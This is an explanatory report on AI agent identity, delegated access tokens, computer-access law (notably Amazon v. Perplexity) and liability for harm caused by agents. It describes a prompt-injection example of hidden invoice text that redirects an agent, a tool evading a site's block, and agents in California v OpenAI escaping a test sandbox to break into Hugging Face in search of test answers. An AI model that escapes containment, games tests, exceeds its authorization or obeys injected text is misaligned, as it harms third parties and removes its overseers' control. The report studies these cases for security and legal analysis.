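An AI agent usually has to log in somewhere before it can order or pay for anything. Software has had accounts on computer systems for decades, so security staff can classify an AI agent more easily than banks or courts can. But the account only determines what the computer lets the agent do, and whether the login was lawful depends on computer-access law, which is about people and what a computer's owner has permitted.

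### Users, service accounts and workloads

Security staff usually sort whatever connects to a system into a few types:

- A human user is a person with an account, who logs in with a password, a phone or a fingerprint.
- A service account belongs to software. A program that backs up a shop's files every night might use one, often with a password that stays the same for years.
- A workload is a running program with its own credential. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, an issuing system checks which program is running and where, then gives it a credential that soon expires.
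- A device is a machine, such as a laptop, that can prove which machine it is.

They also use the word "insider" for anyone with legitimate access who might misuse it, deliberately or by mistake. The term describes a risk, so an insider can hold any type of account.

An AI agent is technically a workload, like a backup program. A backup program does the same thing every night, so an administrator can list in advance the files it needs. But an AI agent chooses its own steps and reads text written by strangers, so its risks are closer to those of an employee. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, the AI agents that handed over 124 emails already had legitimate access to the mailbox, as an insider would.

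### Authentication, authorization and least privilege

Authentication means checking who or what is making a request, and authorization means deciding what that party may do. When the shop's purchasing manager logs in to a supplier's website, the password shows that the request comes from the manager's account. A separate rule lets that account place orders but not change the supplier's prices.

Least privilege is the principle that each user or program should have only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in a 1975 paper on computer security. The principle limits damage from mistakes as well as attacks. If the purchasing agent had only been able to read the supplier's catalogue and submit orders, it would have had much less opportunity to damage the database.

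The principle is harder to apply to AI agents because nobody knows exactly which steps an agent will take. If its permissions are too narrow, it keeps stopping to request more. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that use a model to set the permissions for each task. This saves work, but the model can set them badly. Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received, but this helps little if the agent received too much.

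### Borrowing a login or holding a credential

The simplest way to give an AI agent access to a website is to let it use a person's login. The agent works in a browser where the person has already signed in, and its actions appear under that person's account. This works on almost any site without the site operator's cooperation. But the agent can then do everything the person can do, and the site's records do not show which of them placed an order. Cutting off the agent may also mean logging the person out or changing the password.

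If the agent has its own credential, the shop can give it fewer permissions, track its actions separately and revoke its access without affecting anyone else. This requires the website to accept such credentials. The website's operator also needs to know whom the agent is working for, which a credential identifying the agent does not show by itself.

### Delegation with OAuth token exchange

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service without knowing the user's password. The program receives a token, a piece of data that the service accepts as proof of permission. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, lets a program exchange one token for another, and the new token can identify both the user and the agent.

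Suppose the manager logs in and allows the purchasing agent to order from a supplier. The agent sends the manager's token and its own token to an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It asks for a new token that works only with the supplier's ordering system. If the server's rules allow this, the new token might contain the following:

| Field | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| "sub" (subject) | The manager's account |
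| "act" (actor) | The purchasing agent |
| "aud" (audience) | The supplier's ordering system |
| "scope" | Read the catalogue and place orders |
| "exp" (expiry) | 15 minutes from now |

The "act" field makes this arrangement delegation under the standard. Without the field, it would be impersonation, because the supplier could not tell the agent from the manager. If the purchasing agent hands the job to another agent, the new token can name both, but the supplier must base its decision on the current agent, and the earlier one is named only for information.

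The scope is narrower than the manager's own permissions, which might include changing the delivery address or closing the account. But "place orders" sets no price limit. The supplier's system and the authorization server would need a shared way to express one, and the supplier's system would have to enforce it.

Canceling the manager's original token does not necessarily cancel the new one either. RFC 8693 defines the exchange as a one-time event, and whether a cancellation carries over depends on the system. A short expiry time is a useful precaution because a forgotten token then stops working within minutes.

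### Authenticated delegation for the purchasing agent

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, so that outsiders can check an agent's permission. A third party should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has granted the permissions it needs. For the shop, the process might work like this:

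1. The purchasing manager logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who users are. It issues a token identifying the manager.
2. The firm that runs the purchasing agent supplies a token identifying the agent, with some information about what it can do.
3. The manager writes an instruction such as "buy stock from our usual suppliers, up to 10,000 dollars per order, until Friday". Software turns it into precise permissions, and the manager checks them.
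4. The manager approves a delegation token that links the manager, the agent and those permissions.
5. The agent presents the tokens to a supplier, whose system checks the signatures, the expiry date and whether the manager has withdrawn permission.
6. The supplier compares the order with the limits, rejects the one for 60,000 dollars and keeps a record.

South and colleagues argue that this can work much as it already does when people let a calendar application read their calendar. The third step is the most likely to fail, because "our usual suppliers" could mean three companies or thirty, and a busy manager may approve the wrong list.

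The system also helps websites that ban AI agents to recognise and refuse the purchasing agent, so developers whose agents are unwelcome have a reason not to use it. A site can demand a delegation token from any software that identifies itself as an AI agent, but it will not ask for one from an agent that looks like an ordinary browser.

### The confused deputy problem

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared computer. A program that translated users' code had permission to write to a protected folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file told the program to save some output under that file's name, and the program overwrote it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used a permission it held for one purpose to serve somebody else's request.

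An AI agent with its own broadly authorized account can make the same mistake. If everyone at the shop uses one agent that can read the payroll, a junior employee might get salary figures by asking it. Token exchange helps because the agent would answer using only that employee's permissions.

It helps less when the misleading request is inside something the agent reads. A supplier's invoice might contain hidden text telling the agent to email the shop's customer list to an outside address. The token is valid because the agent is working for the manager, who is allowed to see the list, but the instruction didn't come from the manager. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the invoice as text and may not distinguish between them. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Educated Guesswork, a technology blog, treats it as a new category of threat that arises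 when a browser uses a model to process untrusted input.

Least privilege can still limit the harm. If the purchasing agent has no permission to send email, the hidden text in the invoice cannot make it email the customer list. An operator can also require a person's approval for unusual actions, although people who see dozens of approval requests a day may stop reading them.

### Limits that last longer than one request

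A token can permit each of several requests that are harmful together, such as the two 9,000-dollar orders in the previous section. The Bounded Agents system handles such cases by tracking each session's history and a running budget. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter version that reserves part of an overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. If the shop's daily limit were 15,000 dollars, one of the orders would fail even if the agent sent both at once.

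Under the proposal, each agent is also checked against the organization's record of who may approve what, which covers human staff too. The purchasing manager's signature would not be enough if the shop had never let that manager approve orders of this size.

Revoking access is more complicated when people share an agent. If two managers have each given an agent access and one of them leaves, VERA, another system that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* discusses, removes only the departing manager's grant. The agent keeps its access as long as the other manager's grant is valid.

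In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper proposing a project to develop practical guidance on AI agents. The project would examine how organizations could identify agents and control their access with existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The centre invited comments until 2 April on topics including delegation, record-keeping and prompt injection. NIST also started a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. It is unclear whether the proposed project has since produced finished guidance, which would generally be voluntary for private firms.

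According to The Regulatory Review, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would direct NIST to identify technical standards for authentication between AI agents and online platforms. Consumer agents would also need documented permission from their users that is limited in scope and can be withdrawn.

### Whose permission does the law require?

A user can give an AI agent their password and all of their account's permissions even if the website's operator forbids AI agents. The main US statute on such conflicts is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Among other things, it prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It is mainly a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

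The CFAA does not define "without authorization", and courts have narrowed the law's reach. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, someone with a valid login exceeds authorized access by opening files that are closed to them, but not by opening permitted files for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorization. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) discusses both cases as background to the dispute over AI agents. Neither settles that dispute, because a shopping agent uses a private account and the site's operator objects to the tool, not the purpose.

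The closest precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a website that combined people's accounts from several social networks, and Facebook users let it use theirs. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had refused. It compared Power to someone who has a friend's permission to open a safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw that person out despite the friend's permission.

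### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon using the customer's account. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

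Amazon (2025) complained in a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity that the Comet browser hid its AI agent by identifying itself as Google Chrome. According to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it. Amazon sued that November under the CFAA and a similar California statute. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it expects to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined Amazon's advertising.

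On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's systems without authorization after Amazon told it to stop, even though the customers had given permission. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and required Perplexity to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal.

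On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction without deciding whose permission counted. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, because the customer had. The court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and said the customer used it from their own computer. The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* on this point. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability, and relied on the principle that courts should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

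McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but stresses how narrow it is. The judges said they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents and did not rule out other claims against Perplexity. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that they did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. They also left open the possibility that a developer could sometimes be the one accessing a website through its AI agent.

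The court was right that software cannot break a statute that applies only to persons, but this does not explain why the person responsible must be the customer. Perplexity is also a legal person, and its servers compute where the Assistant should click. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts expensive disputes over how much help a provider can give before a court treats it as the one accessing the site. An agent that runs entirely on its developer's computers and logs in from there would resemble Power's service much more than Comet.

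The ruling could also put customers at legal risk. The judges wanted to protect customers from criminal liability, but decided that customers were the ones accessing Amazon. If a later court finds that the access was unauthorized, the customer is the obvious defendant. The judges confirmed in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service.

The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil liberties organizations supported the narrower reading for a different reason. They argued that journalists and researchers also use automated tools with accounts that volunteers lend them. A rule against Perplexity could have made some of that work a crime, and it would have given large platforms a strong legal weapon against competitors. Still, operators have good reasons to keep some software out. If any customer could overrule them, it would be harder to stop tools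 that put other customers' data at risk.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The lower court does not appear to have ruled on it. Amazon had also just blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, and warned Muse's users that an unauthorized AI agent breached the terms they had accepted. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin (2026) observes that the complaint and the action against Muse both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

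### Was the purchasing agent's login lawful?

In the purchasing example, the agent logged in to a website whose operator bans AI agents. If it used the shop's account from the shop's computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests the shop, not the developers, accessed the site.

If the ban appears only in the terms of service, the shop has probably broken a contract, and the operator can close its account or sue for any loss. The Ninth Circuit said in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. The shop takes a much greater risk if it uses the agent after the operator has told it directly to keep the agent away, or if it gets around a block on the agent. A court could then apply *Power Ventures* to hold the shop itself liable under the CFAA. If the agent used a password it had found somewhere, the shop had no permission of its own to pass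 on to the agent.

The shop could also say that it never meant the agent to visit that site. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that AI agents are testing hacking law's assumption that a human intended the break-in, and that Congress may need to act. If the shop told the agent only to find cheap stock, and the agent got past a block by itself, it is hard to identify anyone who intentionally accessed the site without authorization. This defence weakens once the shop learns what happened and leaves the agent running.

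The same gap matters more when the harm is serious. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that after AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into other systems, lawmakers and legal experts began debating whether the CFAA, consumer protection rules or new statutes could apply to the companies that built the agents. An intent requirement is harder to apply to a company that was careless with its software than to a person who broke in deliberately.

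European law also focuses on intent and the owner's permission. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalize intentional access "without right" that breaks through a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is without right if neither the owner nor another right holder has authorized it and national law does not permit it. A court might ask whether an account holder counts as a right holder who can authorize an AI agent, a question close to the one the Ninth Circuit avoided.

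### Valid tokens and legal authority

Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They are promoting their own system for registering agents, but this point doesn't depend on it.

Suppose the shop's internal rules let its purchasing manager approve orders of up to 5,000 dollars, and the manager signs a delegation token for 10,000. The signatures are all valid, but the manager had no actual authority to grant that much, so whether an 8,000-dollar order under the token binds the shop depends on apparent authority. An order can also bind the shop without a valid token, if a seller's system accepts an expired one and the shop later ratifies the order.

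A token also does little to establish who should pay for damage. The supplier may have given the purchasing agent valid permission to change records in its database, but the supplier did not agree to let the agent corrupt them. The access records can show which agent made the changes, which account it used and who approved the permission. They may also help the supplier prove that the shop asked for far more access than the agent needed. They are much less likely to show whether the model, the software around it or the shop's instructions caused the mistake.

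## Who is liable under existing law when an AI agent causes harm?

Access records may prove that the shop's AI purchasing agent corrupted the supplier's database, but the supplier cannot sue the agent for the cost of repairs because it is not a legal person. Allen and Gamper reject both personhood for AI and the view that it is a "mere tool", but they still conclude that liability must ultimately rest with a human being or another legal person (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026).

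A person harmed by an AI agent can seek to hold its supplier liable mainly through negligence, product liability and vicarious liability. In the United States these rules are mostly state law, so liability can vary by state.

### *Moffatt v Air Canada*

Air Canada has already tried to blame its website's chatbot for misinforming a customer. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about discounts for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline did not give the discount after the trip. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but did not get the discount.

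In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that Air Canada owed its customers reasonable care but had not shown that it took such care to keep the chatbot accurate. It ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Blycha and colleagues cite the decision as authority that a deployer is responsible for an automated agent's conduct.

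The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. One company, the airline, ran the chatbot on its own website for its customers, and anyone could compare the wrong answer with the airline's policy. The supplier in the purchasing example faces three companies and an error that may be much harder to explain.

### What the victim must prove in negligence

To succeed in a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. California's general rule, which the Legislature's *AB 316* analysis restates, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves, and it does not exclude software.

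Foreseeability is the most disputed issue when an AI agent causes harm. People are generally liable only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, and nobody can predict exactly what an AI agent will do. Blycha and colleagues respond that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the precise way it came about. They cite *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and a freak explosion burned him. The House of Lords held that it was enough that burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

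On this approach, the shop does not escape liability merely because nobody would have guessed which commands the purchasing agent would run. Published incidents also make it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) cites a report that Operator, an early AI agent from OpenAI, spent somebody's money without authorization. But the outcome depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. "Damage to data" is easy to foresee when software has access to a database, but "damage to a supplier's data by a program that was only supposed to place orders" is harder to foresee, at least if the shop did not know that its account could change the supplier's records.

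The victim must then show what a careful person would have done differently. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. If the purchasing agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing 100,000 dollars of damage to a supplier's database, the expected loss is 2,000 dollars a year. If it costs 200 dollars to have an administrator remove the agent's permission to change records, the shop should do it. Paying someone 30,000 dollars a year to approve every action would cost far more than it saves, so the shop is not careless if it leaves out that precaution.

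No one knows the probability (P) that a new AI agent will cause harm, and it may change whenever the developer updates the model. An accident doesn't prove carelessness either. Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from an accident that would not normally happen if everyone had been careful, but even a carefully built AI agent makes mistakes.

Causation is a separate problem, because the victim has to link the harm to somebody's particular failure. In negligence, that failure need not be intentional, and a driver who never meant to hit anyone can still be liable. The Regulatory Review is therefore too strong when it writes that tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. Even so, a particular failure can be hard to links to the harm. If the supplier complains that the developer tested the agent badly, the developer can reply that better tests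 would not have found this error. Running the agent again may not settle the argument, because the same request can produce different actions.

If a criminal uses hidden text to make the purchasing agent corrupt the database, an attack known as prompt injection, the criminal is liable but may be impossible to find. Other defendants can sometimes argue that the crime broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak when they should have guarded against that kind of crime, and prompt injection is now a well-known risk.

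### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislature passed this rule, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers the shop and both developers in the purchasing example.

A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The shop may argue that no reasonable shop would have expected an ordering account to have access to those records, but it may not argue that it isn't responsible because the agent changed them by itself. Both arguments can rest on the same evidence, so judges will have to decide when a defendant is using the permitted argument to bring back the forbidden one.

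Under AB 316, the victim still has to prove carelessness or a defect, and a defendant who would otherwise have won on the merits is still not liable. Companies in the supply chain can still blame each other, so Baker McKenzie expects the usual product liability doctrines on defects, component parts and failures to warn to play a significant role in California cases.

The statute also has no rule for dividing the loss when several developers' agents combine to cause it. Suppose the purchasing agent asks another firm's agent to update the order, and the second agent misreads the request. Srinivasan (2026) proposes three possible rules. Each developer could be liable for the whole loss, each could pay in proportion to fault, or courts could presume that the developer of the agent directing the others is primarily responsible. The presumption would give the victim an obvious first defendant,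 but it could be unfair to a developer whose agent gave a clear instruction that another firm's agent ignored.

### *California v OpenAI*

California's lawsuit against OpenAI is testing whether a developer can foresee what its AI agents will do. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and believes they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

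California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, removed safeguards while testing them, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the intrusion days later, from Hugging Face. The complaint adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

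This is a strong way to argue foreseeability, because a developer that knows its agents do unexpected and harmful things can hardly claim that it had no reason to contain them. The number of earlier escapes matters for the same reason, although a harmless escape gives less warning than one in which an agent attacked someone.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since July (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless.

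The case may be less informative about negligence than its facts suggest, because California is not suing for negligence. It is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, partly on the ground that OpenAI allegedly misled people about its safety practices, and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order changes, take away related profits and impose penalties of up to 2,500 dollars per violation for each defendant. It does not have to prove Hugging Face's losses, as Hugging Face would if it sued. AB 316 may not apply directly, because it concerns harm "to the plaintiff", which here is the state. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

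### Product liability in the United States

Product liability lets the supplier sue the firms that made the AI agent, not only the shop. American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a cracked bottle. A design defect is present in every copy. A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

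A bad decision by an AI agent rarely resembles a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked bottle, because every customer gets the same model. The supplier would probably allege a design defect instead, and in many states it would have to describe a reasonable alternative design. It would struggle to show that the developer should have trained the model differently, but could much more easily propose conventional software around the model, such as a check that blocks any command to delete or overwrite another company's records. Warnings help the developer less here because the supplier never saw them.

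Product liability also requires the court to accept that the agent is a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability centres on "tangible personal property". Software that a customer uses over the internet resembles a service, and service providers are usually liable only if they were careless. American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. Florida's suit against OpenAI raises the question directly, with two counts of product liability and two of negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit concerns ChatGPT, but a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would also help people harmed by AI agents.

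If a firm builds an AI agent and uses it only in its own business, a victim may have no product liability claim in the United States, because the firm never sold or distributed the agent. The victim would then have to rely on negligence.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault, and it treats software and AI as products. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from the original text, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*.

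A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A developer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by showing that its AI agent was safe when released. A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates, and for missing security updates, for as long as it controls the software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

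The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, or its link to the damage, once the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

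Suppose a family's AI agent, told to free some storage space, deletes ten years of photographs. Under American negligence law, the family might have to explain what the developer did wrong. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, it could argue that deleting irreplaceable files was an obvious malfunction, and the developer would have to show otherwise. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) highlights claims for lost data as one of the changes for German consumers.

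Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the property is used exclusively for work, and loss of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent wastes. For example, a consumer whose agent spends 600 euros on headphones instead of 100 has no claim under the directive.

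A firm that only uses an AI agent is not liable as a manufacturer unless it has substantially modified the agent outside the original manufacturer's control. Agents put on the market before the new rules' starting date stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a later substantial modification can bring them under the new ones. This exception may soon matter more than the starting date for agents that are updated often.

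Several countries will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, Baird (2026) counted three member states that had written the directive into national law and twelve that had draft legislation. Germany's new rules start on 9 December. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky. The delay affects victims because a private party normally cannot use a directive to sue another private party until national law implements it. An Austrian court would have to interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows, and a victim who still lost out might have a claim against the state.

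### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims outside product liability. It would have left national negligence rules in place but made them easier to use. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

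The presumption addressed causation, which is the hardest thing to prove in a case involving an AI agent. A victim may be able to prove that a firm skipped a required test, but not that the test would have prevented the agent's mistake. The proposal would also have helped companies, which cannot claim under the Product Liability Directive.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face have revived the debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for a new proposal. One gap is harm that AI agents cause during testing. The Product Liability Directive applies only once a product reaches the market or enters service, so it probably would not cover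 an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory.

The European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about whether to bring back AI liability rules (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, a European victim who cannot use product liability depends on national negligence law, which differs among the 27 EU countries.

### Risky agents without intentions

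Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its employees' mistakes, but not for the AI agent's own mistakes, because the agent is not an employee. If the purchasing manager carelessly gave the agent far more access than it needed, the shop must pay for the manager's mistake. A developer is likewise liable for its engineers' carelessness. Vicarious liability does not apply when every human took reasonable care and only the AI agent went wrong.

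Some wrongs also require a particular state of mind. For example, a seller commits fraud by making a statement it knows is false. If the seller's AI agent invents a safety certificate and no human at the company knows, it is hard to say who committed the fraud.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts stop looking for intentions in AI and use objective standards. Courts already do this with people. Contract law asks what a reasonable person would have understood a party to mean, and negligence law compares a driver with a reasonable driver whatever the driver was thinking. Ayres and Balkin would apply this approach in two ways:

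- Where the law needs an intention, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions.
- Where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly, recklessly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the AI would have to act reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that subjective standards exist to protect human freedom. American law makes it hard for public figures to win defamation suits because the fear of liability might silence honest critics. An AI program has no political liberty and does not censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to give its users the same protection. One objection is that people do fear liability, and a developer might make a chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all. Ayres and Balkin accept that listeners have rights too, but answer that the law does not excuse a person who knowingly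 defames someone just because others wanted to hear the statement.

Presuming that an AI agent intends every foreseeable consequence of its actions goes further than the rule for humans. Under the tort rule that Ayres and Balkin cite, a person intends a result if they know it is certain or substantially certain to follow, but a foreseeable result may be quite unlikely. Courts applying the presumption could therefore treat an ordinary accident as an intentional wrong, which can carry punitive damages. The presumption would be safer if courts applied it only to consequences that the agent's actions made very likely.

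Ayres and Balkin also argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. Existing law does not meet this standard, since the shop would be liable for a human buyer's carelessness even if the shop itself had done nothing wrong.

Their proposal does not clearly remove this difference. In some places they compare the user to an employer who answers for an employee, which suggests judging the agent's conduct against that of a careful human buyer. Elsewhere they say that judging an AI agent objectively means asking whether people took reasonable care in designing, training and using it. The supplier would win more often under the first standard, because it could point to the agent's mistake itself. Their main example of the second is defamation by a chatbot, where they compare the model to a badly designed product instead of a careless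 journalist. This kind of carelessness can be hard to prove. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a suit over false accusations by ChatGPT, partly because the plaintiff had not shown that the company was careless.

### Using an AI agent's workings as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang offer a method for finding the human fault. They imagine a user who asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful instruction, the developer sold a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the software. The user and the developer can each cite the agent's autonomy as a reason they aren't liable.

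Under their "operational agency" framework, a court would examine three features of the AI agent and use them as evidence about the people behind it:

| Feature of the AI agent | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Its pursuit of goals | Intent |
| Its ability to predict outcomes | Foresight |
| Its safety features | The standard of care |

The court would then draw a graph of how the users, developers and AI agents influenced each other, and divide responsibility among the humans and companies without making the agent a legal person.

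The safety features are the most useful of the three, because they result directly from human decisions. If CreatorBot had no check on copying and competing products did, that is evidence that its developer was careless. The other two are less closely tied to human decisions. An agent may have predicted that its actions would break the law when no human knew they would, and it may have pursued a goal that its developer tried to train out of it. The method also requires logs and design documents that the defendant usually holds, so the victim needs a court order before the analysis can begin.

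In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) likewise propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They argue that this approach serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without giving AI any rights. Courts could adopt either method gradually, but both work only if there is a human or company to blame.

### Five doctrines and three kinds of deployment

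Rajagopalan examines what happens when no such person can be found. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, Rajagopalan tests five liability doctrines against each of the three kinds of deployment introduced earlier, which are the columns of the table below. One doctrine, enterprise liability, makes a business bear the losses its activities typically cause. The table's entries apply general American law to Rajagopalan's categories and do not come from the paper.

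| | One firm builds and deploys | Separate, known developer and deployer | Nobody identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency law | The firm answers for its human staff. Extending the rule to software would make it answer for the AI agent too. | The parties can dispute which of them is the principal. | There is no known principal. |
| Product liability | The claim may fail if the firm never distributed the agent. | The developer may be liable if the agent is a defective product. | There is no known manufacturer or seller. |
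| Enterprise liability | The loss falls on the firm's business. | A court must decide whose business created the risk. | There is no known business to charge. |
| Negligence | The victim must show that the firm built, tested or supervised the agent carelessly. | The victim must trace the harm to one party's carelessness, or to both. | There is no known conduct to judge. |
| Strict liability | The firm pays if the law imposes strict liability on the activity. | The rule must specify who pays. | There is nobody to pay. |

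Rajagopalan finds that every doctrine fails in the third category because there is no one to hold responsible, though the doctrines fail at different points. Strict liability makes a claim easier to win by removing the need to prove fault, but the victim still has to name a defendant. *California v OpenAI* and *Moffatt* both belong in the first category, so they could focus on what the company had done.

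In some cases in the third category, an owner exists but is hidden, and a court can order a hosting company or payment firm to reveal the account holder. *How to Count AIs* (2026) stresses how hard this tracing could become when one agent uses models from several companies, including open systems of unknown origin. In other cases, the owner may have died or abandoned the agent, and no investigation will find a defendant.

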